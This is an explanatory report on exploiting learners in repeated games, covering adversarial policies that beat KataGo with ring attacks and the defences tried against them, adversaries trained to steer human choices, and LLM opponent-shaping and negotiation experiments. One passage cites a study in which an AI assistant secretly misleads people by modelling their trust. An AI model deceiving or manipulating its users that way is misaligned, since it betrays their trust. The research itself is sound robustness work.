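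If one player's machine has n states and the other's has a fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰, the larger machine's advantage disappears as n grows. The smaller player can defend itself by drawing n moves at random from its equilibrium strategy and repeating that sequence forever. In matching pennies, this means tossing a coin n times and cycling through the results. To exploit the repetition, the opponent has to remember which of the 2ⁿ possible sequences it is facing. A machine with too few states for this can do noticeably better than chance against only a tiny share of the sequences.

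With enough states, the larger machine eventually wins every round. It stores a reply to every possible n-state machine, identifies its opponent from the early moves, and then predicts every later move. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) puts the threshold for matching pennies at about 2ⁿ states. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proves that a machine of roughly this size can beat every n-state machine in all but a finite number of rounds, and that a substantially smaller one cannot. This threshold is about a million states for a 20-state opponent and about a quadrillion for a 50-state one.

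With about 1.999ⁿ states, the larger machine already comes close to winning every round, so its advantage doesn't appear suddenly at 2ⁿ. Neyman and Spencer leave open how the advantage grows at lower exponential rates, and how long the larger machine needs to identify its opponent.

These theorems show only how well a limited player could do with a well-chosen machine. In matching pennies, a player who wins by matching and always copies the opponent's last move is using a two-state machine, and loses every round after the first to another two-state machine that simply alternates. Ben-Porath places no limit on the thinking used to choose a machine, but a player who chooses badly can be exploited by an opponent with no more memory.

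An opponent with exponentially larger memory lowers the weaker player's floor, the average payoff it can guarantee itself, to what it can guarantee when the opponent predicts its moves. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, the floor falls from 0 to −1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game, it stays at the mutual-defection payoff, because defecting guarantees that much even against an opponent who predicts it. Neyman and Spencer also show that in mixed-motive games the equilibria include essentially every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least their floors. So memory affects how hard each player can punish the other, but does not determine how they divide what lies above the floors.

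### A floor far below the surplus

A player who receives its security value has lost nothing by the standard used for zero-sum games, but in a mixed-motive game it may have missed all the gains available above that value. The security value was 0 in both the last section's prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation paid 1, and the ultimatum game, where the players had one unit to divide each round. Retreating to the safe strategy can also give up these gains. In matching pennies it means playing the equilibrium, but in the prisoner's dilemma it means defecting forever.

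If both players in a constant-sum game have low regret, their average payoffs must be close to the game's value. In a mixed-motive game, low regret doesn't determine how the players share the surplus. Suppose one player in Hawk-Dove always plays hawk and earns 3 a round, while the other always plays dove and earns 1. Neither has any regret, because each is playing its best reply to the other. By taking turns as hawk, they could produce any average in between.

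*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) proves that for every outcome consistent with the two players' regret guarantees, some pair of learning rules reaches it. Both rules follow a shared schedule. If the other player departs from the schedule too often, a rule switches permanently to ordinary no-regret learning, so its regret guarantee holds against any opponent.

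Low swap regret is a stronger guarantee than low ordinary regret, but it can lower a player's payoff. Brown and colleagues describe games in which a player facing an opponent with low swap regret does at least as well, and sometimes better, by keeping only its ordinary regret low. They also show that in almost every game without an equilibrium in fixed moves, at least one of two low-swap-regret players could make a lasting gain by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games are an exception, because a player gains nothing there by committing to a strategy.

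### Threats that cost the exploiter more

The learner in a mixed-motive game has bargaining power because it can destroy some of the surplus. In the Up-Down game from the first section, suppose Row plays Up 35% of the time to get Column to reply Right.

| Column's reply | Row's payoff per round | Column's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.65 | 0.70 |
| Left | 1.65 | 0.65 |

Replying Left lowers Column's payoff by 0.05 a round and Row's by 2. Column could keep replying Left until Row agrees to play Up every time. That agreement would give Row 3 and Column 2. Row has a good reason to accept, because it would still get more than the 2 it gets at the equilibrium.

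A no-regret learner can't carry out this threat for long. Refusing adds 0.05 to its regret in every round, so it soon learns to reply Right instead. The threat also doesn't work against an exploiter that can't change its strategy, such as a fixed extortioner. In a zero-sum game, Column has no such threat, because any payoff it gave up would go to Row.

### Being led to a better outcome

An exploiter sometimes leaves the learner better off. For example, suppose two shops each choose a low or high price every day. The exploiter's payoff is listed first.

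| | Learner: low | Learner: high |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter: low | 2, 2 | 5, 1 |
| Exploiter: high | 1, 4 | 4, 5 |

The exploiter earns more by setting a low price whatever the learner does, and the learner's best reply to a low price is also a low price. Both therefore set low prices in the only equilibrium, and each earns 2.

If the exploiter instead commits to a high price half the time, the learner earns 3 on average from either reply. If the exploiter sets the high price slightly more often than that, the learner does better by setting a high price too. The exploiter then averages about 4.5 and the learner about 3, so both do better than at equilibrium. A no-regret learner will learn to set the high price without any agreement. Because the learner has only two actions, Deng and colleagues' theorem also implies that no schedule can earn the exploiter more than 4.5 in the long run.

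The exploiter's best commitment in the Up-Down game left Column with 2/3 a round, less than the 1 it had at equilibrium. The result differs from the shop game because the exploiter's change of play has a different effect on the learner's old reply. In the shop game, the learner's low price becomes more profitable when the exploiter charges more, so the exploiter has to offer even better terms to get the learner to change its price. In the Up-Down game, Column's old reply of Left becomes worse when Row plays Up, so Row can get Column to switch even though Column ends up with less than it had at equilibrium.

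von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that a player who commits to its best mixed strategy gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. As Column's result shows, the player who follows has no such assurance.

The table compares the learner's position in the two settings.

| | Zero-sum game | Mixed-motive game |
|---|---|---|
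| What a low-regret learner can lose | At most its regret, measured against the game's value; the loss per round shrinks toward zero | Up to its whole share of the surplus in every round, though it may also gain from being led |
| What a learner with a fixed false belief can lose | The gap between the value and its worst payoff, for as long as the belief lasts | The same kind of gap, plus any surplus it could have shared |
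| Floor | The security value, which is also the equilibrium payoff | The security value, which may be far below what cooperation pays |
| Limit on the exploiter's long-run average against a no-regret learner | The game's value | The Stackelberg value in some cases, and more against many mean-based learners |
| Available responses | Return to the safe strategy, or exploit the exploiter's own mistakes | Return to the safe strategy, refuse at a cost to both sides, bargain for a better split, or follow the exploiter's lead |

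## Why do very strong game-playing systems lose to weak but targeted opponents?

An equilibrium strategy would guarantee a Go program its security value, but nobody can compute one for a game with about 10¹⁷² possible states. Developers usually train Go programs by self-play instead, in which a program plays a huge number of games against copies of itself and learns from the results. People then run the program as a frozen policy. KataGo, a free Go program trained this way, plays far better than any human in ordinary games, but one of its strongest versions lost more than 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

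### What self-play leaves out

In fictitious self-play, one idealised form of self-play, each new version of a program learns the best response to an even mixture of all earlier versions. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture converges to an equilibrium. But a neural network that learns by trial and error may find only a modest improvement on its current play rather than a best response.

A program that trains only against its latest version can also forget what it has learned. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. A program that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its previous version each time without ever becoming harder to beat.

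Self-play also teaches a program only about the positions that its own games reach. If the program misjudges a certain shape on the board, but neither copy of it ever builds that shape, training won't correct the mistake. Ordinary opponents rarely build the shape either, so the program can have a high win rate against them despite the mistake. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that conventional self-play makes a program robust only against a small region of the space of possible opponents.

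### Training against a fixed victim

An attacker can search for such mistakes directly by training against the victim itself. Because the victim's policy is fixed, its moves become part of the environment:

P(next state | state, attacker's move) = sum over the victim's moves of P(victim's move | state) × P(next state | state, both moves)

The attacker therefore faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. It doesn't need to know these probabilities, because it can play the victim many times and reinforce whatever wins. Researchers call the resulting strategy an adversarial policy.

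Gleave and colleagues tested this idea on simulated robots that had learned by self-play. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, and the attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and another humanoid tries to block it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and it won because the runner reacted badly to the sight of it.

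To confirm this, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner.

| Blocker | Blocker's win rate, normal runner | Blocker's win rate, runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | at most 1% |

Blockers that moved at random or lay still beat the runner less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win. When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversarial one.

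The attack did not always work. In a sumo game, where a robot loses if it falls, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It won 88% of matches against one victim, but only 62% and 45% against two others, where normal opponents did better. It also did poorly when the robots had four-legged bodies, which gave it fewer ways to influence what the victim saw.

### The attack on KataGo

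The robots played worse than humans, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) therefore attacked the Go program KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. The program then improves these guesses by searching possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

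The adversary began with a randomly initialised network and learned only from its own moves in games against frozen copies of KataGo. It started with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. A program trained by self-play normally looks ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It could query this network on any position but could not see its weights.

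The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, ending the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy with a rule against premature passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It exploited a different weakness and also beat the unpatched program.

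| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help it.

Unlike the deeper reasoners described earlier, the adversary has no model of its opponent's beliefs. The sender in the ultimatum game deceived the receiver by planning around what the receiver would believe about it, whereas the adversary only predicts KataGo's moves, and its predictions leave out KataGo's search. The adversary also beats KataGo without being better at Go, since amateurs beat the adversary and KataGo beats amateurs.

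### Rings of stones

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it.

The adversary lures KataGo into building a large group that forms a ring around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often drops only one move before it loses the ring.

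Nobody is entirely sure why this happens. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator suggests that the network relies on shortcuts that work for ordinary groups. For example, an eye usually offers no protection if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule can fail for a group that forms a ring, because stones that look cut off at the eye may be connected around the other side. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network has little chance to learn the exceptions. Wu adds that people usually grasp the idea soon after someone explains it.

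The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, even though it was predicting their moves with KataGo's network. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak would normally win none of these games.

People can also use the adversary's strategy. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선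 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). He apparently won by ordinary play.

### Three attempts at a defence

A good defence has to work against new attacks as well as the one that prompted it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's training games from hand-built positions containing rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated over nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. KataGo's network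 at the time processed the board mostly through local patches, which might have explained its trouble with large rings.

| Defence | Win rate of earlier attacks | Win rate of a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 90% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The attack on the hand-built defence used 8% as much computing power as the defence, and the attack on the nine-round defence used 26%. With 512 visits, the vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, but it lost 78% to the new adversary even with 65,536 visits.

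Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings, with small changes in size, position or contents. These changes hardly matter to a human defender, but the networks did not reliably apply what they had learned about one kind of ring to another. One attack on the hand-built defence instead exploited an unusual case of the rule against repeating a position, and got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits.

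The defences made attacks harder. One ring attack's win rate against KataGo's December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. KataGo's developer then added positions from the new attacks to its training, but another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The arms race gave better protection against one independently trained adversary, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

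Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since a new architecture did not remove it. Other designs may still help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that combining local processing with a transformer lowered the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24% on 24 recorded ring games. But the hand-built defence also achieved a low rate on recorded attacks before Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against it.

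In 2026, KataGo moved to transformer networks. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo now plays better and misreads complicated fights less often, but it gives no results for ring positions. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now judges most known ring positions correctly, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved because there are too many variations to cover by hand.

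Human players apparently still exploit the weakness. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said people can beat top programs by pretending to play terribly, even after giving the programs nine stones. Ke made the remark in a livestream and did not test a particular network, so it is weaker evidence than a new attack on a 2026 network would be.

### Adding exploiters to the training

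Another approach is to train a program alongside opponents whose job is to find its weaknesses. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, did this with AlphaStar, which plays a video game where two players build armies and fight with incomplete information. They trained a "league" of three kinds of agent:

- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play themselves and past members of the league, and meet the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
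- Main exploiters play only the current main agents and look for weaknesses in them.
- League exploiters play all past members and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Vinyals and colleagues regularly reset the exploiters to an earlier state so that they would find new strategies. An exploiter only needs to be good against the main agents, because its purpose is to make them fix their mistakes. After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players.

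In a smaller experiment, the league scored 6% on a measure of resistance to exploitation with main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added, and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, but its opponents did not know they were facing it and could not practise against it. As Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, the ranking does not measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

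Later tests suggest that league training alone may leave large weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze a league-trained policy in another two-player game and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The exploiter won about 94% of the time. The league-trained policy was still more robust than the one the league started from.

The choice of training partners also matters. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several ways of training agents for a card game. One set of agents kept playing fixed opponents with very different styles in almost 60% of their later training games. These agents did best against four outside opponents, including two language models, but finished near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. None of the outside opponents had trained to exploit them, so their success shows robustness to unfamiliar play, which is easier to achieve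 than robustness to a dedicated attacker.

Tseng and colleagues suggest trying population-based training in Go, or the method behind DeepNash, a program that approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego. They did not test either approach. Stratego has an even larger game tree than Go, so size alone may not rule out using DeepNash's method in Go.

### Measuring exploitability in large games

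In small games, a computer can calculate exactly how exploitable a set of strategies is. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a common definition:

exploitability = average over the players of (payoff from a best response − current payoff)

The result is zero only when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A computer can find the best responses by working through every possible course of the game or by solving linear programs, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does, but neither method is practical for Go.

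In a large game, researchers can train an exploiter against a system and measure how much it wins. The result is a lower bound on how exploitable the system is, because a better exploiter might win more. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The best response is to play paper every time, which earns an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round. An exploiter that has learned only to play rock earns an average of 0, so a test with that exploiter would miss the weakness.

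In Tseng and colleagues' arms race, the adversaries from three of the nine rounds did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look robust. But the final adversary beat all of those versions. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on poor strategies.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiters won about 1 unit a round, out of a possible 2, against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones. This suggests that self-play made Solly harder to exploit, although the exploiters may also have been too weak to find its remaining mistakes.

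A high win rate for the exploiter is more conclusive. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of competitive Pokémon battles, exploiters trained for 3 million steps won almost every game against each of the four strongest agents. One of these agents, trained by fictitious play, could win matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Strong human players also learned to beat it after enough games.

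Training a full exploiter can take a lot of computation, so some methods look only for situations in which a program makes mistakes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for a varied set of these situations without training a new player. This is faster, but a mistake matters less if an opponent can't bring about the situation that causes it.

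### Would a victim that keeps learning do better?

All the victims above stayed fixed while their attackers trained. These experiments show that a policy can be very strong and still exploitable, but they don't measure how much a victim would lose if it could learn during the match.

KataGo's continuing training offers a limited comparison, because it changes the victim between matches. The developers added rings to the training games, which stopped the original adversary: it won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

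Frequent updates could still greatly increase the computing power that attacks require. In their arms race, Tseng and colleagues found that discovering new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. They suggest that a victim could update itself while an attacker is still looking for a weakness, but they did not test this.

A learner might be able to defend itself without understanding the attack. Suppose it uses exponential weights to choose between KataGo and a weak program that always beats the ring adversary. Over 1,000 games against that adversary, Hartline's bound implies that the learner can expect to win at least about 95% of them, compared with about 3% if it always used KataGo. But this works only if the learner already has a program that beats the attack, and if it plays enough games to find out which program that is. An attacker who also plays strong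 ordinary Go could switch styles, and the learner would then be guaranteed only to do nearly as well as if it had used the better of its two programs in every game.

Learning from matches would also expose the victim to the get-taught-and-exploited problem, which a frozen policy avoids.

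## Are people and language models exploited in the same ways?

An attacker could play KataGo any number of times because KataGo's weights stayed fixed. People change as they play, and they won't play hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) therefore trained an adversary against a model that imitated people, then tested it on real people.

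### Practising on an imitation

The imitation was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one choice to the next. It learned to predict people's choices in a task under ordinary conditions. Dezfouli and colleagues then froze its weights and trained an adversary to steer its choices. The network's memory still changed after every reward, so the adversary trained against a model of how people learn during a session. In two of the three tasks, the network also processed each new participant's real choices and gave the adversary a running summary of them.

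| Task | People whose choices trained the imitation | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | Participants chose the adversary's target 70% of the time; an even split would be 50% |
| Press a key or hold back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Trust game | 232 | 209 with a selfish adversary, 155 with a fair one | The selfish adversary earned more than random or fair repayments did; the fair one left the smallest gap in earnings |

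In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would earn the cent. Its goal was to make participants favour one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the session.

In simulations, the adversary began by assigning rewards to the target square several times in a row. It then did so only occasionally, but often enough to keep the imitation choosing that square. Meanwhile, it assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when the imitation was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen. If the imitation did choose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

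This result, a share of choices, measures the adversary's influence but doesn't show how much money participants missed. Always choosing the target would have earned 25 rewards, and so would always choosing the other square. By the regret standard, a participant could therefore follow the adversary's lead and lose nothing, though someone who foresaw the adversary's plan could have collected more.

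The schedule of rewards that worked best depended on the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, the method behind the pricing programs described earlier. It got the algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, so Q-learning was about as easy to steer as people were. The adversary built for people got Q-learning to choose the target only 55% of the time, and the adversary built for Q-learning got the imitation of people to choose it only 58% of the time.

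In the second task, participants saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common ones but not for the rare ones, which made up 10%. The adversary controlled only the order and had no information about how each participant was doing. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people made more mistakes, but kept them spread out enough that participants wouldn't be on their guard. This exploits lapses in attention, so we can't infer much about learning from it.

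The trust game is closest to the exploitation described in earlier sections. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units and could send any part of them to the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever the participant sent, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The participant gains from sending money only if the adversary returns more than a third of the tripled amount. If the adversary returns 25%, for example, a participant who sends 20 units gets back 15.

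The selfish adversary made large repayments at first, especially to participants who had sent little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The auction seller used the same kind of plan when it gave items to a no-regret buyer before overcharging for them. The fair adversary also made high repayments early to build trust, but it aimed to equalise the two players' earnings. If a participant sent 10 units, the adversary would return about a third of the resulting 30, leaving both with about 20.

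The stakes were only a cent per reward or unit, and the experiments don't show whether people would learn to resist after several sessions. Researchers later applied the approach to conversation. In *Learning to Lie*, three people answer trivia questions with an AI assistant that is secretly working against them. The assistant learns a model of how their trust in it changes and uses this model to mislead them.

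### People who teach the machine

People can also be the exploiters. In *Rage against the machines* (2010), Duersch, Kolb and colleagues ran a large internet experiment in which participants played a market game against a computer. The participant and the computer each chose how much to produce, and the price fell as their total output rose. Participants knew they were facing a computer but not how it made its choices. The computer used one of five rules: best reply to the participant's last move, fictitious play (best reply to the participant's whole record), reinforcement learning, trial and error, or imitation.

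Participants often tried to shape the computer's later play, which Duersch and colleagues call "strategic teaching". Every rule was open to exploitation except imitation.

A simple version of the game shows why. Suppose that the price is 108 minus total output, but never below 0, and that production costs nothing. In equilibrium, both players produce 36 and earn 1,296 a round. The best-reply rule subtracts its opponent's last output from 108 and produces half of what remains. If a person always produces 54, the computer settles at 27. The person then earns 1,458, the Stackelberg value when only fixed outputs are allowed, and the computer earns 729. But the person can do still better by repeating three outputs:

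| Round of the cycle | Person produces | Computer produces | Price | Person earns | Computer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 0 | 44 | 2,816 | 0 |
| 3 | 44 | 22 | 42 | 1,848 | 924 |

The person earns nothing by flooding the market in round 1, but this makes the computer stop producing in round 2. Over the cycle, the person averages about 1,555 a round and the computer about 308.

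The same approach fails against a rule that copies whichever player earned more in the last round. Suppose both produce 36 and the person raises output to 54. The price falls to 18, and the person earns 972, which is less than before but still more than the computer's 648. The computer therefore raises its output to 54 too, instead of cutting it, and the price drops to 0.

But the person can't lead the computer to a better outcome either. If both produced 27, each would earn 1,458. But when the person cuts output to 27 as an example and the computer stays at 36, the person earns 1,215 and the computer earns 1,620. Because the computer earns more, it doesn't copy the cut. Imitation resists exploitation in this game, but it also gives up gains both players could have shared.

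Participants in the extortion experiment gave up money by refusing to cooperate with a program that took too much. People can therefore resist some pressure that works through learning, and they can also apply it themselves. In the trust game, however, participants had no warning at the start, because the selfish adversary looked generous until it cut its repayments.

### Shaping a model while it trains

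Language models also learn from rewards during training, which makes opponent shaping possible. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested this with two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters. One copy was a naive learner and the other a shaper. In each round, both models read a description of the game and answered with a letter that stood for a move.

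In each training trial, the two models played five 20-round games in a row, with five such series running in parallel. The naive learner received only the previous round's moves as input, and it updated its weights after every game to raise its own payoff. The shaper also received a running count of how often each pair of moves had occurred since the trial began, and it updated only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff over all five games. Like M-FOS, it could therefore learn which early moves raised its payoff later in the trial.

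In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In Chicken, each player gets 2 if both swerve and loses 5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper | Naive learner's security value |
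|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |

In Chicken, the naive learner ended up swerving every time, which was its best reply to a shaper that never swerved. Pairs without a shaper also settled into one player swerving and the other going straight, but which player swerved varied from run to run. The shaper gained by ensuring that the naive learner was always the one to swerve.

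The other two results are more severe. A victim of extortion cooperates because it earns more that way than by defecting, but this naive learner cooperated almost every time for 0.10 a round, when defecting would have guaranteed it 1. In matching pennies, it lost nearly every round, like the follow-the-leader player.

A learner with a no-regret guarantee could not stay in either position for long. The naive learner instead used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training method that makes small changes to a policy based on its results. It may have stayed there because a model that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it gets little evidence that defecting would give it a higher payoff. The payoffs in the table come from 100 test games played after training ended, so they show how far the shaper had pushed the learner by then, but don't prove that it could have kept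 the learner there indefinitely.

To test whether the shaper won simply because it had more information, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the moves made so far in the current game. This made almost no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed learner earned 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, but when different letters stood for the opponent's moves, which changed how it tended to play at the start, the informed learner earned 1.00 and the opponent 3.00. The shaper still won with those letters, so its advantage seems to have come from learning across the opponent's updates.

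The shaper averaged at least 3.95 in the prisoner's dilemma whether its opponent initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. It reduced its own cooperation more slowly against opponents that often defected at first, because they needed more encouragement before it could exploit them.

Shaping could also benefit both models. In a stag hunt, two players who both hunt a stag get 4 each, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing, so hunting a hare is safer. Pairs of naive learners usually hunted hares and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both models hunted stags and averaged 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then led the naive learner to cooperate and cooperated in return. The naive learner earned 2.86, compared with 1 without a shaper.

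These experiments show that shaping can work on a language model under favourable conditions. Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and opponent. In matching pennies, they also cut the naive learner's learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, because two naive learners otherwise settled on predictable moves. They tested each shaper on the same learner it had trained with, so the results don't show that it could exploit one it hadn't trained with. Larger models that negotiate in full sentences may behave differently.

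If a developer kept training a deployed model on its interactions with other agents, those agents could shape what it learned without access to the training system.

### Better bargaining without shaping

Most studies of bargaining between language models test models with fixed weights in single negotiations, so a model may get poor terms simply because it negotiates badly. To show that an opponent exploits learning, researchers would have to establish that the opponent's earlier moves changed the victim's later play and that the opponent gained from this change. For example, they could have two models bargain many times, with and without a record of earlier deals, and see whether the stronger model's advantage grows when the weaker one can learn from it.

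*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) compared six models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In one game, a seller with a cost of 40 and a buyer who valued the item at 60 negotiated a price. Each model played 120 games in each role, 20 against every model, including itself. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a weak buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles.

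Gemini 2.5 Pro also did well as the proposer in an ultimatum game with several rounds of offers, keeping an average of about 83 of the 100 units against GPT-4.1 mini. Ríos and colleagues describe such results as exploitation of weaker models. In this report's terms, the results show only that one model bargains better than another, because the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

A larger study gives a more detailed picture. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller in a supply chain. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, and the seller did not. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. The nine models came from three companies:

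| Group | OpenAI | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-32B |
| Weakest | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B |

When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the strongest group captured 98.9% of the possible joint profit, the middle group 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%, before any deduction for delay. More capable models also made fewer serious mistakes. The models were instructed to reject any contract with a negative profit, but in the weakest group, one side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations, even though its opponent was no stronger. For GPT-4o-mini alone, the figure was 36.2%. The strongest group never accepted such a contract.

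Capability also affected how the profit was divided between two OpenAI models. The table gives the buyer's share.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 got more than GPT-5-mini would have in the same role against the same opponent. When the two models faced each other, GPT-5.2 took 64.8% as the seller and 52.3% as the buyer. When selling to GPT-5-mini, it held out about 0.4 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did when selling to GPT-5.2.

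Between companies, the pattern is less simple. The next table again gives the buyer's share, this time for the strongest model from each company. (The 59.1% follows from the averages that Liang and Xu report.)

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro sells | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

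Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings, partly because it got 66.7% of the profit on average as a buyer. But that average includes games against Qwen3-Max, by far the weakest seller, and Qwen3-Max did not play against itself in mixed pairings. When buyers faced the same seller, Qwen3-Max was always the most successful. Averaged over both roles against the other two companies' models, Gemini-3-Pro got about 57% of the profit, GPT-5.2 about 49% and Qwen3-Max about 44%. Qwen3-Max came last because its poor results as a seller outweighed its good results as a buyer.

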